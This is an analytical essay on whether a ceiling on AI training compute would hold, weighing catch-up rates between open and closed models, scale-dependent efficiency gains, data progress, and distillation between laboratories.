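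The commenter's point about starting models still matters for a compute ceiling. In January 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In its data on the gap between open and closed models, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5 a capability score of 148, compared with 147 for Grok 4 and 150 for GPT-5, with wide error bars on all three. Kimi K2.5 took about 86 times less compute than Grok 4, but only about 11 times less than GPT-5. A central program that had merged the best laboratories would presumably train efficiently, so the smaller saving is more relevant.

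Training aimed at benchmarks especially distorts estimates of how quickly later models catch up, because later developers know which tests matter and test questions increasingly end up in training data. Artificial Analysis's index made this worse by including tasks in which a model uses software tools, which almost nobody was training models to do in 2023. So some older models may score badly because their developers had other aims.

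One dispute concerns reasoning models, which compute for longer each time someone uses them. A developer can therefore train with less compute and pass some of the expense on to users, but Scher's method counts only the saving. In his Alibaba example, the newer model took eleven times less compute to train than the older one, but by his figures it costs about eleven times more to run through the whole index (about $38, against $3.40). However, Alibaba's own tests put the two models close together before post-training, so reasoning can't explain the whole saving.

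Scher doesn't think running costs matter much for catastrophic misuse. He cites a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, well within a criminal's budget. The commenter replied that today's models are far from being able to do the most dangerous tasks, and that running costs matter for the hardest tasks a model can usefully do. Both seem right about different cases. A government that fears one stolen pathogen design has little reason to care whether it costs $10 or $1,000 to generate, but if it fears a rival running a million AI researchers, the cost of each one matters a lot. The price declines that Gundlach and colleagues found include the extra computing, and Scher treats such trends as a small reason to lower his estimate.

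The commenter ended up agreeing that 3× a year was too low for catching up.

### A forecast that outlived its scale

Scher and the commenter both made testable forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The commenter predicted that a year later the least compute needed for a model to score at least 65 would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23, with a tenfold margin either way. Although the two disagreed, their central figures imply fairly similar rates of decline in the compute needed, nearly 13× a year for the commenter and 20× for Scher.

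Nobody can score these forecasts as written, because Artificial Analysis kept changing the index. The version the forecasters used ended in December 2025, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm then replaced three tests that had become too easy with harder ones, and by 29 September 2026 the index had reached version 4.3. The highest score in early August was 63, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when it released version 4.1.1, so no model reached 65 at that point.

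The same model can therefore score very differently on different versions. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 43.5 in April 2026, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* (2026), which republishes the firm's figures. It scored 32 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*. Doubleword, which hosts the model, lists a score of 18.2 on version 4.3 in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*.

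A fairer test is how little compute anyone would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp itself. In April 2026 that model scored 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* (2026), more than ten points below the small Alibaba model in the same month. An earlier version of the Alibaba model had already matched it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* give both models a score of 144. Alibaba released that version on 25 February 2026, five months after the DeepSeek model came out.

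The training compute of Qwen 3.5 Flash is not public. Like Qwen3-30B-A3B, it uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba also trained it on a similar amount of data, it took roughly 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That would be about a fifth of DeepSeek's total, inside both forecasters' intervals but above both of their central guesses. Alibaba may well have used more data for a newer model. Twice as much would put the compute outside the commenter's interval, though still inside Scher's, and would still mean a 2.4-fold reduction in five months, or about 9× a year. One pair of models with an assumed compute figure is weak evidence, but it is more consistent with a catch-up rate near 10× a year than with one near 3×. A model trained with less compute could also have matched DeepSeek between February and September.

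A smaller DeepSeek model also overtook a larger one in about three months. In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash, which Epoch AI estimates took 9.7 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a nearly fourfold difference. At the end of July, a new version of Flash with the same architecture scored six points higher than V4 Pro on the index, according to Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek must have used some additional compute to improve Flash, and the estimates for the April versions don't include it.

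### Lag measured in months

Much of the public debate about catching up concerns time, such as how many months Chinese models trail American ones or open models trail closed ones. These lags are easier to grasp than compute ratios, but they don't isolate gains in efficiency, because a follower can also catch up by using more compute.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for a model. If efficiency improves 5× a year and the follower's compute also grows 5× a year, the follower matches the model in about nine months. If a ceiling stops its compute from growing, it needs about 17 months. Lags observed while everyone is buying more chips are therefore shorter than they would be under a ceiling, even if efficiency improves at the same rate.

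Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model needs to beat the old leader in only 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

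The lag estimates of four and six months may both be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, and the comparison leaves out models without enough public scores. A closed government program might publish no scores, so outsiders could not calculate how far behind it they were.

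The measured lag also depends on which index is used. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's calculation. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score. scaling01 prefers the second figure because the Artificial Analysis index gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese developers have improved fastest. None of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 tested cyberattack, biological or chemical capabilities, which a government would most want to withhold.

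These figures all measure the lag backward, from the follower's current level to the date when the frontier passed it. Designers of a compute ceiling need to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about 11 months after it appeared, or in a little under nine months if the fastest Chinese laboratories kept to their own trends. Both estimates are extrapolated from short trends, and both are much longer than the backward-looking lag because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

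SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, doubts that a single average lag means much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses a separate set of benchmarks for each. In this account, each era starts when a leading laboratory makes an advance that puts it ahead, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap.

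In the first era, which was mainly about scale, open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an open model from DeepSeek matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and his coauthors conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era.

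Three eras provide limited evidence of a trend, and the halving depends on which closed model starts the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. Starting the third era with GPT-5.2 would make the last reduction in catch-up time less than a third. The study also measures how long it takes to match the first important model of an era, by which time the leaders have usually released better ones. The pattern of jumps and recoveries is still useful for thinking about a compute ceiling, because an average rate can overstate outsiders' progress just after the leader makes a breakthrough and understate it once they have worked out how to copy it.

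A central program's lead over outsiders would be longer than public release dates suggest, because the program could use its model before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they put the corresponding delay for Anthropic's Fable at about 114 days.

### When frontier performance reaches a gaming computer

Models that run on cheap hardware also catch up with the frontier. In a study of models up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card to match the frontier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Its memory can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters if each parameter is compressed to about half a byte.

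The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the 12.4-month figure may be closest to the lag in ordinary use. The memory calculation also assumes fairly short texts, but reasoning models often write answers that need more than twice as much working memory.

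Newer results suggest that small models have kept improving quickly. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters scored within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. The highest score in August 2026 was 63, so the small model was still well short of the frontier.

But training a model takes far more compute than running it on a gaming computer. The consumer-hardware lag measures how quickly ordinary people can use a capability after someone else has paid to produce it. A ceiling on training compute would affect this lag only indirectly, by limiting what developers can train.

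### Who closes the gaps

Nearly all the followers in these studies are substantial companies. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai made most of the recent open models near the frontier. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that Nvidia was expanding its own family of open models. An American ceiling on domestic training would not directly apply to the Chinese companies, and a central program might well absorb some of the American ones.

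Most of the small models on Epoch AI's list, which fit on a consumer GPU, also come from large companies such as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, LG and OpenAI. A few come from smaller groups, including s1-32B, from a collaboration of American universities and research institutes, and a Nous Research model built on one of Mistral's.

At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, a training run the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B's would cost a little over half a million dollars. A university or a small start-up could afford that, so the cost of the final run doesn't explain why small groups are so rare. The price excludes staff and the experiments that come before a successful run, and companies such as Alibaba can also draw on their own data and larger models. The evidence on catch-up therefore shows what well-funded followers can do with a modest final run. It is much weaker evidence of what a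 group could do if its entire compute budget were that small.

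## Whether efficiency gains are as large for small training runs

An outside developer under a compute ceiling benefits only from methods that work in runs below the limit. Most estimates of the efficiency rate g come from years when the largest runs grew four- or fivefold annually, so they combine the gains from new methods with the additional gains that some older methods produce as runs get larger. A developer whose runs can't grow would benefit from the new methods but wouldn't get those additional gains.

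### How an old invention can look like yearly progress

A scale-independent gain saves the same share of compute in runs of every size, so it shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left without changing its slope. A scale-dependent gain makes the curve steeper, so the gap between the old and new curves widens as compute grows.

Suppose the old recipe follows C = k₀ ln F + b₀ and the new one follows C = k₁ ln F + b₁. Let F′ be the compute the old recipe needs to match a new run of F FLOP. Setting the two capabilities equal gives the saving:

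F′/F = a × F^p, where p = k₁/k₀ − 1 and a is a constant.

If the slopes are equal, p is 0 and the saving is the same at every level of compute. If p is 0.3, the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so a method that saves 5× at 10^25 FLOP saves 20× at 10^27 FLOP.

Suppose every developer adopts this method in the same year and nobody invents anything afterward. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, their advantage over the old recipe grows by 5^0.3, or about 1.6×, every year. A researcher who compared each year's best model with the old recipe would report steady algorithmic progress of 1.6× a year. A developer held at 10^25 FLOP would gain 5× when it adopted the method and would see no further gains.

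Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that training larger copies of the same design can look like algorithmic progress. If the Transformer were N times more efficient than its predecessor at 2018 scale and 10N times more efficient at 2025 scale, developers who only trained larger copies of the 2018 design would appear to have made a further tenfold algorithmic improvement. Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 is mostly an artifact of this kind.

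### The Transformer against its predecessor

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the best evidence that this happened. Hans Gundlach and his coauthors started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations made little difference. Moving the normalization step earlier in each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a better encoding of word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

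Together, the innovations the researchers tested explained a gain of less than 10×, and others they took from the literature contributed less than another 10×. The 2024 study's rate implies a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, so most of that gain did not appear at small scale.

To look for the rest, they trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). LSTMs were the leading design for language before 2017 and read a text one word at a time, whereas a Transformer processes a whole passage at once. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times more efficient at a lower loss that took it about 3 × 10^16 FLOP to reach. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3× and 26×.) The efficiency gap between a modern Transformer and one built in the style of 2017 hardly changed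 with scale.

The Chinchilla rebalancing also helps large runs more than small ones. Before 2022, developers followed a rule that put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more data. The old and new rules give similar results in fairly small runs but increasingly different results in larger ones. Gundlach and his coauthors calculated this gain without training models to test it.

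They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2023. In the November 2026 revision, the total gain since 2012 at that scale is 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The Transformer accounts for 72% of this on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 350×. Chinchilla rebalancing contributes a further 3.7×, approximately. The other innovations they counted together contribute only 2.6×, or about 9% a year over eleven years, although this excludes gains from better data.

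The rate also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't improve relative to a plain Transformer, because the advantage over a plain Transformer stays at about 2× whatever the size of the run.

The weakness is that the paper's largest comparison involves about 10^18 FLOP, but it applies the results to runs of 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which are four or five orders of magnitude larger. A small error in the slope becomes a large one over that range. The version listed by the ICML conference gave a total of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, and the revision halved that total. Other reasonable assumptions give totals from 485× to 35,860×, or about 1.75× to 2.6× a year.

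The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Turning off one standard LSTM setting improved the loss of a small model from 6.5 to 5.9, and further tuning might narrow the gap. The extrapolation already looks somewhat high at the scale of 2017. The first version of the paper put the Transformer's advantage at that scale at 91×, while *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20× to 50× from the translation systems of that time. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale seems much stronger than the evidence for how much it grows, because earlier research had also found that LSTMs could beat Transformers in very small models.

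For a developer held at 10^18 FLOP, the first version's figures give a total gain of 155×. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach 2026) spreads this gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives about 1.6× a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* spreads it over 2017 to 2025, which gives about 1.9× a year, or a doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of the gain comes from switching to the Transformer, which outsiders have already done and can't repeat.

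The paper may even understate how much of the efficiency gain depends on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but both are above 2×.

### Progress in models that stay small

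Another way to avoid the effect of growing runs is to look at models that haven't grown. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using fixed training data and eight Nvidia H100 chips. They must document every record, so the history of what worked is unusually complete.

Gundlach used AI models to estimate the training compute behind each record and found that it had fallen about thirtyfold. He spread this over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and got an efficiency gain of 1.6× a year. He started from 2019 because the starting recipe is essentially that of OpenAI's GPT-2. The starting year matters a lot because contestants set all the records in 2024 or later. But they could use everything published since 2019, so a rate based only on the competition years would be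 too high.

The gains were about as large in a version of the competition with 350 million parameters, and still similar in a test with 1.5 billion. If anything, the smaller models gained slightly more. Some of the tricks work only at one size, and the competition's founder has said he doesn't expect all of them to carry over to larger models. This helps small developers, because they can tune their training methods to the model size they are allowed to train. But the competition rewards speed on one narrow target, and some of the savings would disappear on any other task.

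Sanderson and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of innovation by training GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods that they expected to work at any scale, combined with one that mainly makes better use of the chips, reduced the compute needed by 3.5× in the smaller model and 1.8× in the larger. Two methods that they expected to need scale wasted compute in the smaller model and made little difference to the compute needed in the larger.

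They conclude from this that limits on hardware can't stop all progress. That is surely right, but the experiment only weakly supports labelling some methods scale-independent and others scale-dependent. The savings from the supposedly scale-independent methods roughly halved when the model doubled in size, and the scale-dependent methods never produced a saving. Neither trend is firm, because the experiment tested only two sizes and training stopped well before the models had finished learning.

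The cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a rough check. OpenAI trained it in 2019 for about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that his nanochat program could beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training, for about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

Much of that saving would not help a developer under a limit on FLOP. Byrnes suggests a plausible breakdown:

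- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from software that makes fuller use of the chips
- 8× from better data

Only the improvements in algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they give 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Under a cap on chips, software improvements would also count, raising the rate to about 1.9× a year. These figures are Byrnes's guesses, chosen to be consistent with the total, and he says he is no expert on training language models.

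His wider account of progress since 2018 is similar. Apart from the Transformer and scaling it correctly, he thinks better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than 10×. He considers the methods that let models handle long texts very important but can't quantify their effect. Using chips more efficiently takes constant work, and the gains are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. He lists better data separately, along with changes such as reinforcement learning that he doesn't think can sensibly be expressed as efficiency gains.

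The distinction between operations and chip use helps explain some higher estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some double counting. If a company buys more chips, the share of their top speed that it can use might fall from 60% to 40% until its engineers improve the software and restore it to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times faster, but the run needs as many operations as before. Such work seems to matter less in small models, and it contributed only about 1.1× in the speedrun.

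### Whether most of the progress is in data

The experiments with LSTMs and the speedrun both hold the data fixed, so they could miss a large part of the gains. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that they miss most of the gains. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. He attributes nearly all the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also saw huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and quiz questions, much of it resembling the tests used to judge models. Millidge offers this as an opinion from experience, without detailed evidence. He suggests testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

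Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of that experiment. They took a public model recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of them, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by 12×, and better model recipes reduced it by 3.7×. The two gains overlapped, so changing both together reduced it by about 15× over six years (1.57× a year) rather than 44×, the product of the separate gains.

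This supports Millidge, at least for small runs, but the result depends on the test. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. A 2020 data set with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code did worse than the simpler one from 2019, probably because little of that material helps with everyday questions in English. Tests of legal or programming skills might have shown the reverse.

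Gundlach doubts that data quality has improved so much. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going over a small collection of text many times, probably with a poor balance of data and model size, while newer projects go through a larger collection once. He estimates that better data, with the amount held fixed, would have improved efficiency by perhaps 2× to 4× over the period, and that much of the remaining gain came from using data better. Including both raises his speedrun estimate from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized tests such as advanced mathematics.

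| Evidence | Size of run | Includes better data? | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs and Transformers, 2012–2023 | 10^18 FLOP | No | about 1.6× |
| Same experiments, extrapolated | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | No | 2.1× |
| Speedrun, 2019–2026 | 124 million parameters | No | 1.6× |
| Speedrun with estimated data gains | 124 million parameters | Yes | about 2.2× |
| Yearly recipes and data sets, 2019–2025 | 10^19 FLOP | Yes | 1.57× |
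| nanochat, savings in operations only | Enough to match GPT-2 | Yes | about 1.7× |

The small-scale estimates agree quite well, but they all cover published methods, so they leave out whatever the leading companies keep secret. None of them includes much post-training either.

If most progress is in data, small groups gain in one way and lose in another. They can download the best public data sets for free, and careful selection probably helps them more than it helps the leaders. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can tolerate almost any text, and a large run may use up a carefully filtered data set. Forethought cites a study in which filtering improved small runs but harmed runs with enough compute. Unlike the Transformer's gains, which grow with scale, these gains shrink with it, and they would weaken a compute ceiling.

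A compute ceiling doesn't prevent outsiders from buying the kinds of training data that large AI laboratories buy, but few could afford much of it. Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and also buy replicas of websites and computer systems in which to train models. A group that wanted only one narrow skill might need far less data.

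### What a developer under a ceiling gains

Epoch AI now accepts that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scaling up a handful of innovations that help large runs more than small ones. If so, a rate of 3× a year, estimated while runs were growing, is too high for a developer whose runs can't grow. Forethought likewise concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied. If efficiency improved by 1.6× a year instead of 3×, closing a hundredfold compute gap would take almost ten years instead of about four.

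However, this correction matters most for studies that fit a time trend to models of growing size. It matters less for Scher's catch-up rates, which come from models that reached the same score with less and less compute. An old method can't keep reducing the compute needed for a fixed score just because other people train bigger models. Both models in his Alibaba example were Transformers, and the newer one needed a run only one-eleventh as large. The most likely explanations are better data, distillation and training for reasoning, which the small experiments mostly leave out. So it would be a mistake to replace his 16× with 1.6×, which is closer to what a developer gains from published pre-training methods and public data alone.

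Nobody has measured how much post-training depends on scale. Forethought thinks it probably depends on scale to some extent, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, and small models tend to stop improving earlier. But a company with Alibaba's resources can't need a very large scale, because Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model and took less than 10^24 FLOP to train.

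The level of the ceiling therefore matters as much as the general rule. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, outsiders could do training runs far larger than those at which the Transformer, Chinchilla rebalancing and mixture-of-experts models become worthwhile, so they would keep nearly all of the gains from these three methods. They would lose only the extra gains that the methods give in even larger runs, and part of the benefit of any new method that works best at larger scales. With a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP or below, they would also lose much of the benefit of the three existing methods.

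## Whether outsiders would keep improving if the leading program closed its work

Even under a generous ceiling, outside developers can only use methods they know about. So far, they have caught up while companies sold access to most frontier models and published much of the research behind them. A central program could end both. It might keep its best models for government use, publish nothing and stop its researchers from changing employers. Measured catch-up rates would then overestimate how fast outsiders could improve, by an amount that depends on how much they had relied on the leaders' models and research.

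Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, describes three ways for a laboratory to make up for a lack of compute. It can train on a stronger model's outputs, copy a leading laboratory's methods, or invent its own. Ho is writing about companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. He asks whether such companies can compete at the frontier, so he counts a method only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Outsiders under a compute ceiling have an easier task if they only want to match a fixed capability, because any method that works brings them closer, even if it helps the central program just as much.

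### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. In the original method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so outsiders use a simpler version. They send the teacher many questions, collect its answers and train the student to predict those answers.

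The best public data come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its first major reasoning model. DeepSeek used R1 to write 800,000 examples and trained existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. The paper describes ordinary training on text, although Ho describes the models as learning from R1's probabilities. Anyone able to collect R1's answers could therefore have done the same.

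The table gives the results for the Qwen students. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and active parameters are those the model uses for each word.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
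| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but does only a little better than guessing on GPQA, which has four answer choices per question. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities.

Small models seem to learn more from a good teacher model than from reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher. It scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI research projects developed.

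Distillation also took very little compute. Ho estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). As a rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per active parameter to write a token and six to train on one. Writing the examples with R1 therefore took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the largest Qwen student on them once took about 8 × 10^20. Even if DeepSeek discarded many answers and trained on the data several times, the total would be a tiny fraction of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself.

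### What a count of the student's compute leaves out

A full count of the compute behind a distilled model would include training the student, training the teacher and generating the teacher's outputs. Most rules count only the student's training run, as writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind point out in a joint essay. Generating the outputs can take substantial compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, a small model trained on an unusually large amount of synthetic text, it came to about a quarter of the pre-training compute.

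Ignoring distillation makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and an outsider later reaches the same level with 10^25. Comparing the two runs would suggest a tenfold gain in efficiency. But if the outsider distilled the leader's model, nobody has yet found a way to reach that level from scratch with 10^25 FLOP. Without the leader's model to learn from, the outsider might have needed 4 × 10^25. The tenfold figure is accurate while the leader sells access to its model, but too high for outsiders once the leader closes its program.

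The size of this distortion is uncertain. Ho calculates that distilling R1 reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. He distrusts such a large difference and looks for models that kept a broader range of skills.

One is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models, data and methods. Ho reports that it outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. The paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the model only as "close to" Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Distillation was only one part of Ai2's method, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. The saving also excludes the compute used to produce the synthetic data, which was millions of GPU hours according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*.

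His other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Ho tentatively concludes that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, which is enough to narrow a tenfold gap but not to close it. Distillation can save much more for someone who wants only one narrow skill. If the leading program closed and outsiders lost a fourfold saving, they would fall behind by about 15 months at an efficiency rate of 3× a year, or about 7 months at 10×. This would be a one-time setback, and their later progress need not be slower if they have other sources of improvement.

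### How much Chinese laboratories owe to American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale unauthorized distillation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mostly targeted reasoning, programming and software tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Anthropic argues that the companies' rapid advances depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, but does not estimate how much.

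Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect. There were fewer than a fifth as many of them as there were examples in the data DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. A similar data set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But he warns against judging by quantity, because researchers have often found that outputs from a particular teacher model make a student model worse.

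In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

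China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Beijing had already said in July that American companies trained on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). American officials made similar allegations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month. Several researchers replied that there was no evidence for them, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

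Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the models improved, a point EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes about Anthropic's disclosures. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, accepts that benchmark scores can't distinguish home-grown progress from distillation.

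The way developers now train reasoning models provides better evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a teacher's answers can't replace them. Producing these attempts takes most of the compute, and the developer needs that compute whether or not it has a teacher. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as this stage grows. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that it mainly helps at the start of post-training, by giving a model its first examples of how to reason in a new field, and a great deal of work remains after that.

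Beren Millidge takes a similar view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). His strongest example is R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 10% to 71%, according to Epoch AI, and the reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Millidge adds that Chinese companies distill because it is cheaper, and that if they had to, they could pay their own experts for worked answers, as American companies do.

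Everyone in this argument has an interest in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips, while Lambert and Millidge both work for organizations that train on other models' outputs. Still, it seems safe to conclude from R1-Zero that a large, well-equipped laboratory could manage without American teacher models. A small laboratory might not, because R1-Zero started from a very large pre-trained model, and the much smaller model that DeepSeek trained without a teacher did far worse than its distilled counterpart. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that restricted access to frontier models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories much more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data.

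### Teachers that a closed program could not withdraw

A central program can stop selling access to its own models, but it can't delete open weights that people have already downloaded. Developers already train new models on the output of open-weight models. The American laboratory Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

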